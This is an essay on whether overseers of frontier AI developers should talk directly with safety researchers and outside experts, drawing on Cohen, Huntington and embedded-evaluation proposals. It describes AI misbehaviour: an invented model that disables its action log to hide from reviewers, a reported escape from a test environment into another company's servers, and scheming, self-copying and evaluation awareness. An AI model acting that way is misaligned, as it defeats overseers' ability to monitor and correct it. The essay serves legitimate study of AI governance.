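# Should overseers of frontier AI developers speak directly with safety researchers and outside experts?

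## Who stands between overseers and safety researchers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their executives decide what to train, how much to test it and when to release it. Overseers check those executives without running the company themselves. They are directors, who sit on the board; trustees, who at Anthropic elect most of the board; and regulators, who act for a government.

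Overseers learn most of what they know about a model's dangers from executives, who heard it from managers, who heard it from the people who ran the tests. Those people are working-level researchers, meaning employees who do safety research or testing and are at least two levels below the chief executive. People disagree about whether overseers should also speak with these researchers directly, and about how much overseers should consult outside experts. An outside expert is a specialist who does not work for the developer and who either advises the overseer or assesses the developer.

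### The reporting line

A reporting line is the sequence of managers through which a finding normally reaches the board or the regulator. OpenAI outlines its own in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm. A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, "OpenAI Leadership" approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, oversees those decisions. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place makes the final decision on whether a model is safe to release, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Some of this may change, since the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

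An invented example shows what can happen to a finding on such a line. A researcher gives an unreleased model 1,000 long software tasks. In 40 of them, the model switches off the log that records its actions, and in 25 of those, its written reasoning mentions that somebody reviews the log. The researcher thinks the 25 cases matter most because they look like concealment. She sends her team lead a six-page report.

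The team lead can hold the report back, perhaps for a good reason, such as a fault in the test that made the log look like a stray program slowing the machine down. The lead asks for the test to be fixed and rerun, which takes two weeks and produces 12 cases in 1,000. The lead also writes the one-page summary for those higher up, which opens, "Log tampering fell to about 1 per cent after a fix to the test." That is true, but the 25 earlier cases are now in an appendix.

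The internal safety group reads the summary in the week before a launch, along with material on several other risks. When OpenAI updated the framework, it explained that its group can recommend anything from approving deployment to further evaluation or stronger protections. In the example, the group could ask for the full six pages or a month's delay, but it settles on "rare tampering, covered by existing monitoring" and recommends release. Outside experts may also advise at this point. *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's May 2026 document on how it meets Californian and European law, says the company "may" seek independent opinions to help the Safety Advisory Group assess a deployment, but does not commit it to doing so.

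The chief executive then accepts the recommendation, rejects it or sends it back. He also has a large say in what the board hears, how soon, and in what words. He is weighing this risk against a launch date, competitors and everything else the company does. The paper for the board committee reads: "Safeguards judged sufficient; one residual issue under monitoring." A director can ask what the residual issue is, but the sentence gives her little reason to, and if she does, the answer will probably come from the executive who wrote it.

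The regulator comes last and may receive nothing. At OpenAI, staff first judge whether an event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is. They investigate, and the company then assesses whether the law requires it to report. A test result that harmed nobody might not qualify, and the regulator would then see at most a line about it in the model's published safety report.

Nobody in this story lied. What happened is called filtering, the loss or softening of bad news as it passes up the reporting line, whether or not anyone intends it. The same steps were also useful. The second run removed a real error, and the safety group compared the finding with other risks that the researcher knew little about. Part-time directors also could not read six pages on every test. But directors who see only the summary cannot easily tell whether it left out a mistake or a warning.

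Outsiders can seldom tell what information was passed up a company's reporting line. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Two months later, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, wrote that the public still did not know whether anyone had told OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee about the earlier isolation failures.

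### Forms of contact

Skip-level access is contact between an overseer and staff that does not pass through the managers between them. In the example, the committee's chair would hear about the 25 cases from the researcher herself. The chief executive may know about the meeting and even have suggested it, as long as no manager relays the message. Such contact can vary widely in who starts it, who picks the researcher and whether anyone keeps a record.

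The least formal kind of contact is a chance conversation, such as one between a director and a researcher seated together at a company dinner. It requires no planning and leaves no record, and the director hears only from whoever happens to sit nearby. With a standing meeting, the committee might see the testing team every quarter, with or without the team's managers. Because the meeting happens whether or not anything has gone wrong, a researcher can attend without signaling a problem.

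An interview during an assessment has a narrower purpose. An inspector, law firm or outside assessor investigates a specific question, chooses employees who may know the answer, and records their replies. With a complaint line, the employee starts the process by sending a formal report to a director, compliance officer or government agency, usually because the ordinary route seems to have failed. Fear of retaliation, meaning dismissal or other harm to an employee because of what they reported, is most obvious here.

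Real contacts do not always fit one of these descriptions. In the autumn of 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* directly to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They gave their side of the dismissals and asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations. They also wrote that Balesni, while still an employee, had talked to board members and top executives about his work on agreements between companies, and had checked in with his managers throughout.

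Outside experts reach an overseer in other ways, including as hired advisers and embedded assessors. A hired adviser answers questions for whoever hires him. When OpenAI's board set up its safety committee in May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that the company would retain experts to support the committee's work, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin. If the committee had chosen and paid the advisers itself, they would have had less reason to please the executives. An embedded assessor belongs to an outside organization but works inside a developer for a time to assess its safety work. The assessor has what GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls "employee-like access" to systems, staff and documentation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four such organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

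### Asking and directing

An overseer can listen to a researcher without becoming her manager. The chair of a board committee, for example, may ask what she found, how sure she is and what she would test next. But telling her to repeat the test by Friday, or to stop work on the model, would be directing her work, which gives her two bosses and leaves her team lead answerable for work that somebody else ordered. An overseer who wants something done can tell the chief executive, who has the authority to order it and can take the blame if it goes badly. The political scientist Eliot Cohen describes a similar arrangement between civilian leaders and their generals as an "unequal dialogue", in which the civilians question officers closely and keep the final say.

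Stokel-Walker reports that, under a memorandum OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in 2025, OpenAI's committee can require the company to change its safety procedures, or even to halt the release of a model that otherwise meets the company's own thresholds. The committee can use these powers without giving instructions to individual researchers.

A question from a powerful person can have much the same effect as an order. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified during the trial of Elon Musk's suit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. Not For Private Gain quotes him adding that "in many other times" it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also ended up delaying the model. Those questions went to the company. If a director instead sends a pointed question to a junior researcher, she may well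 drop other work to answer it, and her manager will want to know why.

### Directors and regulators

Directors are part of the company and owe it a duty. Together, they can usually question the chief executive at will and, as a last resort, replace him, but they depend on the company for nearly all their documents. Their duty varies between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider more than shareholders' interests. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic says it must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's directors work under a stricter rule on safety and security.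 The attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose consent OpenAI needed for its restructuring, obtained a commitment that the directors would consider only the company's mission on those matters.

A regulator is outside the company, owes it no loyalty and works through legal powers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and they risk penalties if they break it. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A researcher may reasonably want a lawyer present when she speaks to a regulator, because what she says may become evidence against her employer, whereas what she tells a director normally stays within the company.

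### The Safety and Security Committee and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a company the nonprofit controls, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, oversees safety and security across both organizations.

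Its membership has changed since 2024. At first it included Altman, three other directors and five senior staff: the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security, and the chief scientist. In September 2024 OpenAI made it independent of management. Fortune (2024) named the members as Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. In November 2025 the committee still consisted of Kolter and three other directors, according to Fortune (2025). The change removed Altman, whom the committee was checking, but it also removed the senior researchers, so the members now have to seek out technical staff who used to sit on the committee with them.

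Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, bringing it to five members if the earlier four all still serve. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. The Foundation, however, announced him as a director of the Foundation and only a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year and a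 15% risk within three, and said he hoped to bring expertise to the committee.

Kolter is also an observer at OpenAI Group. Fortune reported that he may attend all of its board meetings and see the information its board gets about AI safety decisions. That information has already passed up the reporting line to the board. The committee's members are all part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

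Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from the laboratory than the board is. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect four of its seven directors. Anthropic says they also advise the board and the company's leaders on critical decisions. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees as of October 21, 2026: Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive, who is the chair; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty. In the invented example, a trustee would hear about the log after the board did. Even the board might have no say in the release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that Anthropic's executives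 defer to the board on such a decision.

### Three positions

Those who favour direct access as a right think an overseer should be free to speak with any researcher or outside expert at any time, without asking management first. Those who favour access through management think overseers should get their information from the executives accountable for it, and should ask those executives to bring in researchers or experts when a subject requires them. Those who favour access on written terms think overseers and assessors should speak with staff directly, under rules agreed beforehand about who may talk to whom, on what subjects, and what may be done with the information afterwards.

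## The case for speaking directly with researchers and outside experts

Supporters of a right to direct access argue that an overseer who hears about a company only from its executives cannot really check them. The fullest defense of this idea is in *Supreme Command* (2002), by Eliot Cohen, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University. Cohen was writing about statesmen and generals, so the value of his argument to a company director depends partly on how closely a company resembles an army.

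### Cohen's argument about war leaders

Cohen was attacking what he called the "normal theory" of relations between civilians and soldiers, which he traced to the political scientist Samuel Huntington. The theory keeps soldiers out of politics and gives them "as free a hand as possible" in running military affairs (Cohen, quoted in Parker 2002, *Fighting Men*). Under this theory, politicians choose the aims of a war and officers decide how to fight it.

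Cohen argues that some of the most successful democratic war leaders involved themselves closely in military matters. He studied Abraham Lincoln in the American Civil War, Georges Clemenceau in the First World War, Winston Churchill in the Second and David Ben-Gurion in Israel's war of 1948. All four asked about tactics, equipment and campaign plans. According to a short Hoover Institution account of the book, they prodded their officers continually, often to the point of exasperation, and so brought the officers' assumptions into the open. In the Claremont Review of Books, Patrick Garrity summarizes the book as concluding that the highest political authority should be closely engaged with the details of war.

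Cohen wanted presidents to try to understand their generals' position without either deferring to it or simply overruling them. "It's not about bullying or intimidation," he told an audience at Harvard, as The Harvard Crimson (2002) reported. In the same talk he faulted Lyndon Johnson for not asking his generals tough questions about Vietnam. Johnson is more often criticized for meddling too much, for instance by choosing bombing targets himself, but a president can choose targets without ever asking whether the bombing is working.

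### Lincoln's observer at Grant's headquarters

By March 1863 Ulysses Grant had failed several times to take Vicksburg, a Confederate fortress on the Mississippi, and people in the North were saying that Lincoln would replace him. Lincoln's secretary of war, Edwin Stanton, sent a former newspaper editor named Charles Dana to Grant's headquarters with instructions "to report to me every day what you see" (Zavodny, 2024, *Charles A. Dana*). Dana told a friend he was "a sort of official spectator" who also kept an eye on the army's paymasters (*Notable Visitors*, Mr. Lincoln's White House website).

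Dana was soon impressed by Grant and assured Washington that Grant could capture Vicksburg. His telegrams also gave blunt opinions of the officers under Grant, and they spared Grant from writing to Washington every day. Lincoln waited eagerly while clerks deciphered them, then read them aloud, softening the harsher passages. Vicksburg surrendered on July 4. Members of Congress later asked Dana about Grant's habits and fitness for command, and in March 1864 Lincoln put Grant in charge of all the Union armies. Zavodny thinks Grant would probably never have risen so far without Dana.

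Dana's daily accounts to Lincoln are a good example of what direct access can add. Lincoln already had rumors and Grant's own reports, but Dana lived in the camp and his job did not depend on Grant.

Dana was a less reliable witness on other generals. He had no military experience, and he spent far more time talking with William Sherman than with Grant's other corps commanders. He constantly complained about one of them, John McClernand, who he said was unfit for the command "even of a regiment." Zavodny thinks Sherman probably shaped these reports, and calls Dana's judgment of McClernand "far from the truth." Grant had trusted McClernand's corps with the leading role in the campaign, and in the failed assault of May 22 only McClernand's men got any foothold in the fortifications. McClernand did much to ruin himself, however. Grant dismissed him in June after he let newspapers print a boastful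 address, in breach of army regulations.

Dana also tended to tell Lincoln and Stanton what they already believed. Like them, he preferred generals who attacked. His dispatches about the hesitant William Rosecrans in Tennessee were fair, in Zavodny's view, but they destroyed what little faith Washington still had in Rosecrans and helped get him replaced. In 1864 Dana called for the removal of George Meade, whom Grant trusted and kept. Stanton had sent Dana as an independent observer of Grant, but Dana became Grant's advocate. Charles Vincent Spaniolo, in a thesis on Dana's war service, found that Dana at least once withheld information that might have hurt Grant's standing in Washington.

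### Clemenceau at the front and Ben-Gurion's study of the Haganah

Clemenceau became prime minister of France in November 1917, months after mutinies in the French army. He visited the front often, to the dismay of the high command, to see how senior officers were performing and to review the choice of generals down to division level. He had a particular reason to look for himself, because his two leading generals, Ferdinand Foch and Philippe Pétain, disagreed about how to fight. Pétain wanted to hold the front line thinly and stop a German attack further back, while Foch disliked giving up ground. Even if Clemenceau had wanted to defer to his generals, he would have had to decide which of them to believe.

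Clemenceau's visits did not prevent the disaster of May 27, 1918, when the Germans broke through on a ridge called the Chemin des Dames. General Denis Duchêne had packed his men into the forward positions there, against Pétain's instructions. It is also hard to say how much Clemenceau's questions contributed to the victory. *Where the Buck Stops*, a review of Cohen's book, argues that the German offensives of that spring would probably have forced the Allies to seek peace if the United States had not entered the war.

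Ben-Gurion's case is closer to that of a new director trying to understand a company. Parker observes that he had limited military experience when he took over defense at the Jewish Agency, which later became Israel's provisional government. In 1947 he spent several weeks studying the Haganah, the main Jewish militia in Palestine. He met representatives of every branch and examined the militia's equipment, commanders and strategy, according to Segula's *Has the Old Man Lost His Mind?*. He found that the Haganah was preparing for riots and irregular fighters like those of the 1930s, but he expected a war against the armies of neighboring states.

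Ben-Gurion replaced several of the Haganah's leaders and pushed for tanks, aircraft and artillery. Many colleagues thought he had lost his mind. When Israel declared independence in May 1948, its forces had one fighter plane and two tanks, only one of which worked. Most of the weapons his agents had been buying abroad arrived during the war that followed. According to Segula, the state probably could not have survived without them.

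Ben-Gurion knew about the threat before his interviews, however. According to HistoryCentral's *1947 Ben Gurion Leads the efforts to Purchase Arms*, he had warned in December 1946 that the neighboring states might send their armies. The interviews showed him how badly prepared the Haganah was for it. It may also be more realistic for a director to bring her own view of the danger and ask staff whether the company is ready.

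Ben-Gurion kept up the habit in office. In the summer of 1949 he spent a week on a navy boat talking with its officers, and in 1953 he spent about three months visiting army units and sitting in on General Staff meetings before he wrote an 18-point defense plan. But he did not always go around the commanders. In May 1948, during 13 hours of deliberation by the Jewish leadership, he chose two senior Haganah men, Yigael Yadin and Yisrael Galili, to brief his colleagues on the military situation, according to Mosaic (2020).

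His methods also caused serious conflict. A week before independence, nearly the whole Haganah command threatened to resign over his attempts to restructure the military, in what Israelis call the Generals' Revolt. The officers were probably angry about the restructuring rather than his questions, but they had seen the questions lead to it.

### Cohen's choice of cases

Cohen's four main subjects all won their wars. A second review in the Claremont Review of Books describes them as men "who succeeded in war while dominating their military subordinates," and contrasts them with the American leaders who, according to Cohen, mishandled Vietnam and the Persian Gulf by behaving differently. The reviewer found the study enlightening, but such a comparison can mislead because Cohen chose his cases knowing how each war had ended.

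A fair test would also need leaders who questioned their officers closely and lost, and leaders who left their officers alone and won. Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, is an example of the first kind. In October 1863 he traveled to Braxton Bragg's army outside Chattanooga and asked the corps commanders, in front of Bragg, what they thought of Bragg. They wanted him removed. Davis kept him, and in November Grant routed Bragg's army. Davis made a bad decision even though he had heard directly from Bragg's subordinates.

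The war in Iraq raised further doubts. George W. Bush seems to have drawn on the book when he began a radical military program, according to the Royal Australian Air Force's summary of Garrity's reassessment. Cohen was among the experts who met Bush in December 2006, before the president sent more troops. By then American civilians had been involved in the details of the war for years, with little success. Classics of Strategy's *Civil-Military Relations* places the later dispute between Cohen's view and Huntington's in the aftermath of Afghanistan and Iraq.

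The leaders Cohen describes also gave orders and chose and dismissed generals, so their victories cannot show how much their questions alone achieved. Dana's telegrams and Ben-Gurion's interviews do show that a civilian can learn important things by going beyond the usual reports, but not how often this works or whether it works for an overseer who asks questions but doesn't give orders.

### The argument in four premises

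Without its wartime examples, the argument comes down to these claims:

1. Overseers depend on the people they oversee for most of their information.
2. Those people have reasons to shade what they report.
3. People lower down, or outside the company, know relevant things that the reports leave out.
4. Asking those people costs less than remaining ignorant.

If all of this is true, overseers should ask.

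The claim about dependence is empirical, and the reporting line at OpenAI supports it. It is easy to show that executives have motives to shade their reports, but much harder to show that they act on those motives. An executive may report bad news promptly because hiding it would be worse for her later. Working-level researchers and outside experts may know important things that the board does not, but that is also an empirical question, and the answer may differ between companies and from month to month.

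Whether these conversations are worth the delay and friction they cause is partly a value judgment. Someone can count the hours that researchers spend with directors, and perhaps observe whether managers become more guarded, but no measurement can settle how much delay is worth accepting to reduce a small chance of catastrophe. A director as worried as Christiano about losing control of AI would accept a good deal of friction, perhaps more than a director who thinks the danger is remote.

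The argument also depends on researchers telling an overseer what they know and on the overseer understanding it. Dana heard plenty about McClernand but had too little military knowledge to judge what he heard.

Even if every premise holds, it follows only that overseers should sometimes speak with safety researchers and outside experts. To justify a right to do so without permission, supporters must also argue that asking permission would spoil the conversation. In the invented example of the switched-off log, if the committee's chair asks to meet the researcher, the chief executive will know that she is suspicious. He can say that the researcher is busy, suggest the team lead instead, or spend an hour preparing the researcher. With a standing right, the chair could talk to several researchers in an ordinary month without anyone having to explain why.

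### Apollo's case for the access that employees have

The AI safety organizations that come closest to this position mostly want outside assessors to have the right to speak directly with researchers. Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme, meaning they covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 29, 2026) argues that assessors need access equivalent to an employee's.

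Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, the version of a model from shortly before release. Apollo argues that this is not enough, partly because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, well before the public can. For example, a misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo adds that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

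Apollo also argues that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model. An outsider with access only to the model cannot find out whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. The last reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so assessors want to examine its training and internal workings as well as its answers. *Evaluation Awareness*, from IAPS, a separate research institute, also concludes that outside evaluators, including Apollo, lack the time and access for rigorous testing.

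The point about procedures is the strongest reason to speak with staff. Assessing much of the rest requires model checkpoints, logs and computing power. A written procedure can require someone to review every alarm within a day, but only the people on duty may know that the backlog is three weeks long. Apollo Research has also warned that companies may use systems internally before fully assessing them, and that staff may discover what the systems can do by using them. If so, some working-level employees will learn about a new ability before anyone writes a report on it.

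Apollo Research concedes that developers understand their own training runs far better than a third party could. But it argues that detecting scheming takes skills that developers do not need for building products, and that a specialist organization can gather those skills and use them at several companies. An outsider can also examine secret material and publish only the conclusion, which gives the public some reason to believe a claim that the company could not prove openly.

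AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) makes similar demands. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organizations, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the open letter on September 18. It calls for assessors to have the same relevant access as a developer's "highly privileged employees," including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff, and to have "prompt and unfiltered communication" with boards. Together, these would give researchers a second route to the board, through assessors, without managers editing their messages.

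Some of the people making this case have an interest in it. Apollo and Transluce both conduct embedded assessments, and Transluce's chief executive signed the letter. Their reasoning does not depend on that interest, but it may incline them to see the benefits of hiring evaluators. The letter's demands are limited to the access an assessment requires, which is narrower than a right to speak with anyone at any time. When Apollo announced its own pilot at OpenAI in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it accepted "scoped rules of access" for a team of six over four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September.

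### From armies to companies

Generals wanted promotion and glory but had no financial stake in the war comparable to that of executives at AI developers, who commonly hold stock and can lose a great deal of money if a release is delayed. Overseers of these companies therefore have more reason to worry about shaded reports than Cohen's leaders did. Researchers often own stock too, however, so speaking with them directly does not entirely avoid the financial motive.

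Researchers also have less protection than the analogy might suggest. Most private employment in the United States is at will, so an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is legal. Clemenceau, as head of government, could protect the career of an officer who spoke frankly to him. A researcher who speaks frankly to a part-time director still works for a manager who decides her projects and pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he had resigned partly to speak more freely (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

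The difference in resources is even larger. Lincoln had a War Department, a telegraph office and an assistant who could live in Grant's camp for months. Ben-Gurion could set aside several weeks to study the Haganah. The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are part-time and, as far as outsiders can tell, have no staff to watch the company for them. Even with an unlimited right to speak with researchers, a director with a few hours a month might rarely use it, or might speak only with the two or three people she already knows.

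An embedded assessor could do for a board roughly what Dana did for Lincoln, by living among the staff and sending back regular reports. But Dana worked for Stanton, while an assessor enters a developer under an agreement with the company. The conditions in the open letter would reduce this difference by forbidding payment that depends on the findings, protecting assessors from retaliation and giving them their own channel to the board. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

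Wartime leaders could also correct their mistakes faster. Dana said that Grant could take Vicksburg, and within four months Grant had taken it. A director who hears from a researcher that a model is hiding its actions may delay the release and never find out whether the researcher was right. She might trust an alarmist for years, or stop trusting a careful researcher after one warning that seemed unfounded.

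Finally, the leaders Cohen describes could assume that somebody in the army had seen the battlefield. Overseers of AI developers may become less able to assume that researchers have seen the work firsthand. Kokotajlo told the senators that AIs already write almost all the code at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and that these companies are beginning to train AIs to do the whole research process. He expects that people there could end up like a board of directors over a company made up of AIs, relying on explanations that the AIs wrote. A developer's director who spoke directly with researchers would then find that they, like her, relied largely on others' explanations of the work. An assessor with access to the logs might learn more than one who could only interview the staff.

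## The case for going through management

People who want directors to go through management agree that directors need to understand the dangers of what a company builds. They object to directors learning about those dangers directly from staff.

### Huntington's objective control

The theory that Cohen attacked comes from Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Most American military professionals still base their understanding of relations with civilians on it, according to National Defense University Press (2025).

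Huntington started from the old problem that an army strong enough to defend a country is also strong enough to threaten its government. Civilians can try to make the army safe by making it more like themselves, which he called subjective control. As *Huntington in Canada* summarizes the difficulty with this, civilians are never one group. Whichever faction is dominant makes the army serve that faction's interests and demands changes that have nothing to do with security.

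Huntington preferred the division of labor that Cohen criticized, and called it objective control. Mackubin Owens describes it in Classics of Strategy's *Book: The Soldier and the State* as a bargain in which officers get autonomy in military matters and in return obey whoever legitimately holds power.

The bargain depends on how autonomy affects people. Officers who spend their careers mastering their work come to judge themselves by professional standards, but if promotion depends on pleasing a politician, they learn to do that instead. Something similar could happen in a laboratory. A researcher who answers to the head of testing mostly wants her test to be right. If she knows that a director may call, she may begin to wonder which results would interest the director.

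Huntington also warned about direct access in particular. *The Other Clash of Civilizations* (Dodd, 2012), a study by an American army major, describes the arrangements Huntington compared. In the one he thought best, the military chief answers to the secretary of defense, who handles the politics, and the chief has little direct contact with the president. Huntington expected that a chief who could go straight to the president would end up making political decisions himself, because presidents are usually too busy to work out how military and political questions fit together. Dodd's example is Douglas MacArthur, who had direct access to Harry Truman during the Korean War. MacArthur made public statements with political consequences, and Truman eventually dismissed him.

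A safety researcher is far less prominent than MacArthur was, but a director who hears her worries about a model will probably also ask her whether the company should release it. She may know little about the safeguards another team is building or the other risks the company has to weigh. Her answer might still count for more than the head of safety's, simply because the director heard it in person.

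Dodd does not think the arrangement determines the outcome. He writes that all of Huntington's patterns have occurred in American history, with varying success. Huntington conceded that the American constitution makes the pattern he preferred hard to sustain.

Other critics doubt that anyone can separate the two kinds of decision. The political scientist Risa Brooks (2020), in *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, points to Barack Obama's 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan. General Stanley McChrystal pushed for a large increase in troops, and accounts of the review suggest that military leaders underplayed the political obstacles to the campaign they wanted. McChrystal later explained that the war was the civilians' responsibility and that he, as a "technician," needed the troops to meet his operational objectives. Brooks finds this a strikingly narrow view of a general's job, and thinks Huntington's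 norms encourage it.

AI developers face the same difficulty. In the example of the switched-off log, whether 12 cases in 1,000 are acceptable depends partly on how good the test was and partly on how much risk the public should bear. If staff are to answer the first question and the board the second, they need to talk to each other, which is hard to do through a one-page summary.

Huntington's history has problems too. According to Owens, the political scientist Peter Feaver observed that civilians habitually intruded into military matters during the Cold War, and the United States prevailed anyway. In *The Civil-military Problematique*, Feaver (1996) also questions how heavily the theory relies on "professionalism". Huntington trusted officers with autonomy because he expected their training and shared standards to restrain them. Relying on professionalism is a bigger weakness in a company,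 because chief executives have no comparable profession. Safety researchers seem closer to Huntington's professionals than executives do, so his argument could just as well support protecting researchers' judgment from the chief executive.

### One chief executive to hold accountable

The corporate version of the argument relies less on professionalism and more on accountability. A board meets a few times a year and decides as a group, so it cannot run the company itself. It appoints one person to do so and judges that person by the results. If directors deal separately with the staff, it becomes harder to say who was responsible for what.

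This can happen even if a director gives no orders. Suppose the committee's chair hears about the 25 suspicious cases directly from the researcher. The chair is uneasy but decides to wait for the official paper. The researcher, having told a director, stops pressing her team lead. The chief executive later finds out that the chair knew, and takes the chair's silence as consent. If the model then does serious harm, each of them can reasonably say they thought somebody else was dealing with it. When access goes through management, the chief executive has to tell the committee about the cases or answer for not having told it.

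Private conversations can also divide a board. A director with her own sources in the laboratory knows things that her colleagues do not, and they cannot easily check what she tells them. Managers complain that a team lead's decisions are never quite final if a researcher who loses an argument with the lead can take it to a director. George W. Bush's consultations with outside experts on Iraq may have weakened his commanders' authority in the same way.

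Corporate practice only partly supports this position. Some American companies ask directors to arrange meetings with staff through the chief executive or the company secretary, or at least to keep the chief executive informed. Alphabet, the parent company of Google DeepMind, is more permissive. Its *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, last revised in January 2026, give directors access to management and employees "as needed to fulfill their duties" and do not require them to ask the chief executive first. However, Alphabet describes the guidelines as a flexible framework, not a set of legal obligations.

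The more routine contacts at Alphabet depend on executives. New directors meet senior managers during orientation. The board also encourages management to bring along managers who are personally involved in the subject under discussion, or whom senior management thinks the board should get to know because of their potential. Introducing managers for their potential is a sensible way to prepare for succession, but executives are unlikely to choose someone who persistently criticizes the next launch.

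Alphabet's rules for contact with outside experts depend on why directors meet them. The board and its committees may hire advisers at the company's expense without consulting management. But when individual directors meet outside groups that have dealings with the company, Alphabet expects them to coordinate with management, reasoning that management speaks for the company. An AI safety expert could be an adviser one month and a public critic the next, so it might not always be clear which rule applied.

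### Trade secrets and security

Protecting trade secrets gives executives another reason to control these conversations, separate from accountability. A frontier developer's secrets include its training methods and its models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. American law protects a trade secret only if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so careless talk can make a company lose its legal protection as well as its lead over competitors.

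Some of what safety researchers know is dangerous. A researcher may have found a way past the safeguards that stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, or an unfixed vulnerability in a test environment. Spies and criminals would have good reason to target anyone the researcher told.

Sharing such things with overseers and experts can be awkward. Outside directors such as Kolter and Christiano have other commitments. An outside expert may work for two competitors in the same year, and can hardly forget one company's solution to a problem when visiting the other. A researcher talking to such a person has to decide on the spot what she may say. If management arranges the meeting, a lawyer or security officer can settle that beforehand and keep a record of who learned what, which helps if something leaks. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 wanted clear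 rules, and others may too.

This argument is much stronger against outside experts than against directors, who already have a duty to keep the company's secrets. Going through management also does not reduce the number of people who learn a secret. In the invented example, several people knew about the log before any director could have known, and a private conversation would have added only one more.

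The need for secrecy also doesn't explain why an executive should choose who speaks. A company can forbid certain subjects, hold the meeting in a secure room and ban notes, and still let the director pick the researcher. If executives decide case by case what is too secret to discuss, they can also withhold an embarrassing result by calling it secret. A director who isn't allowed to question the researcher would have trouble telling whether the secrecy was justified.

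### Why managers might hire weaker researchers

One economic argument for the chain of command is that letting workers speak directly to top management can give their managers a reason to hire worse staff. *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (Friebel and Raith, 2004) shows this in a model with three people: a principal at the top, a manager, and a worker whom the manager recruits and trains. At an AI developer, these might be a senior executive, a team lead and a researcher.

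The manager is either good or bad at the job, and learns which as soon as he starts. He then decides how hard to look for a good worker. Looking takes effort, but so does deliberately hiring a bad worker, because he has to get the choice past the principal. Hiring a bad worker takes more effort the more closely the principal watches his hiring.

The manager and the worker next carry out a project together, and the principal sees whether it succeeds. If the manager is bad and the worker is good, the worker tries to tell the principal so. Her message gets through with a probability that Friebel and Raith call φ (phi), which is 0 in a company that strictly enforces the chain of command and 1 in one with completely open communication. If the message arrives, the principal dismisses the manager and promotes the worker. If no message arrives, the principal keeps the manager if the project succeeded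 and replaces him with an outsider if it failed.

A good worker therefore both protects a bad manager and threatens him. Suppose the manager's project succeeds 40% of the time with a good worker and 20% of the time with a bad one. Under a strict chain of command, hiring a good worker doubles his chance of keeping his job, from 20% to 40%. But if half of all messages get through, a good worker will expose him after half of the successes, and his chance of staying drops to 20%. If more than half get through, he is safer with a bad worker.

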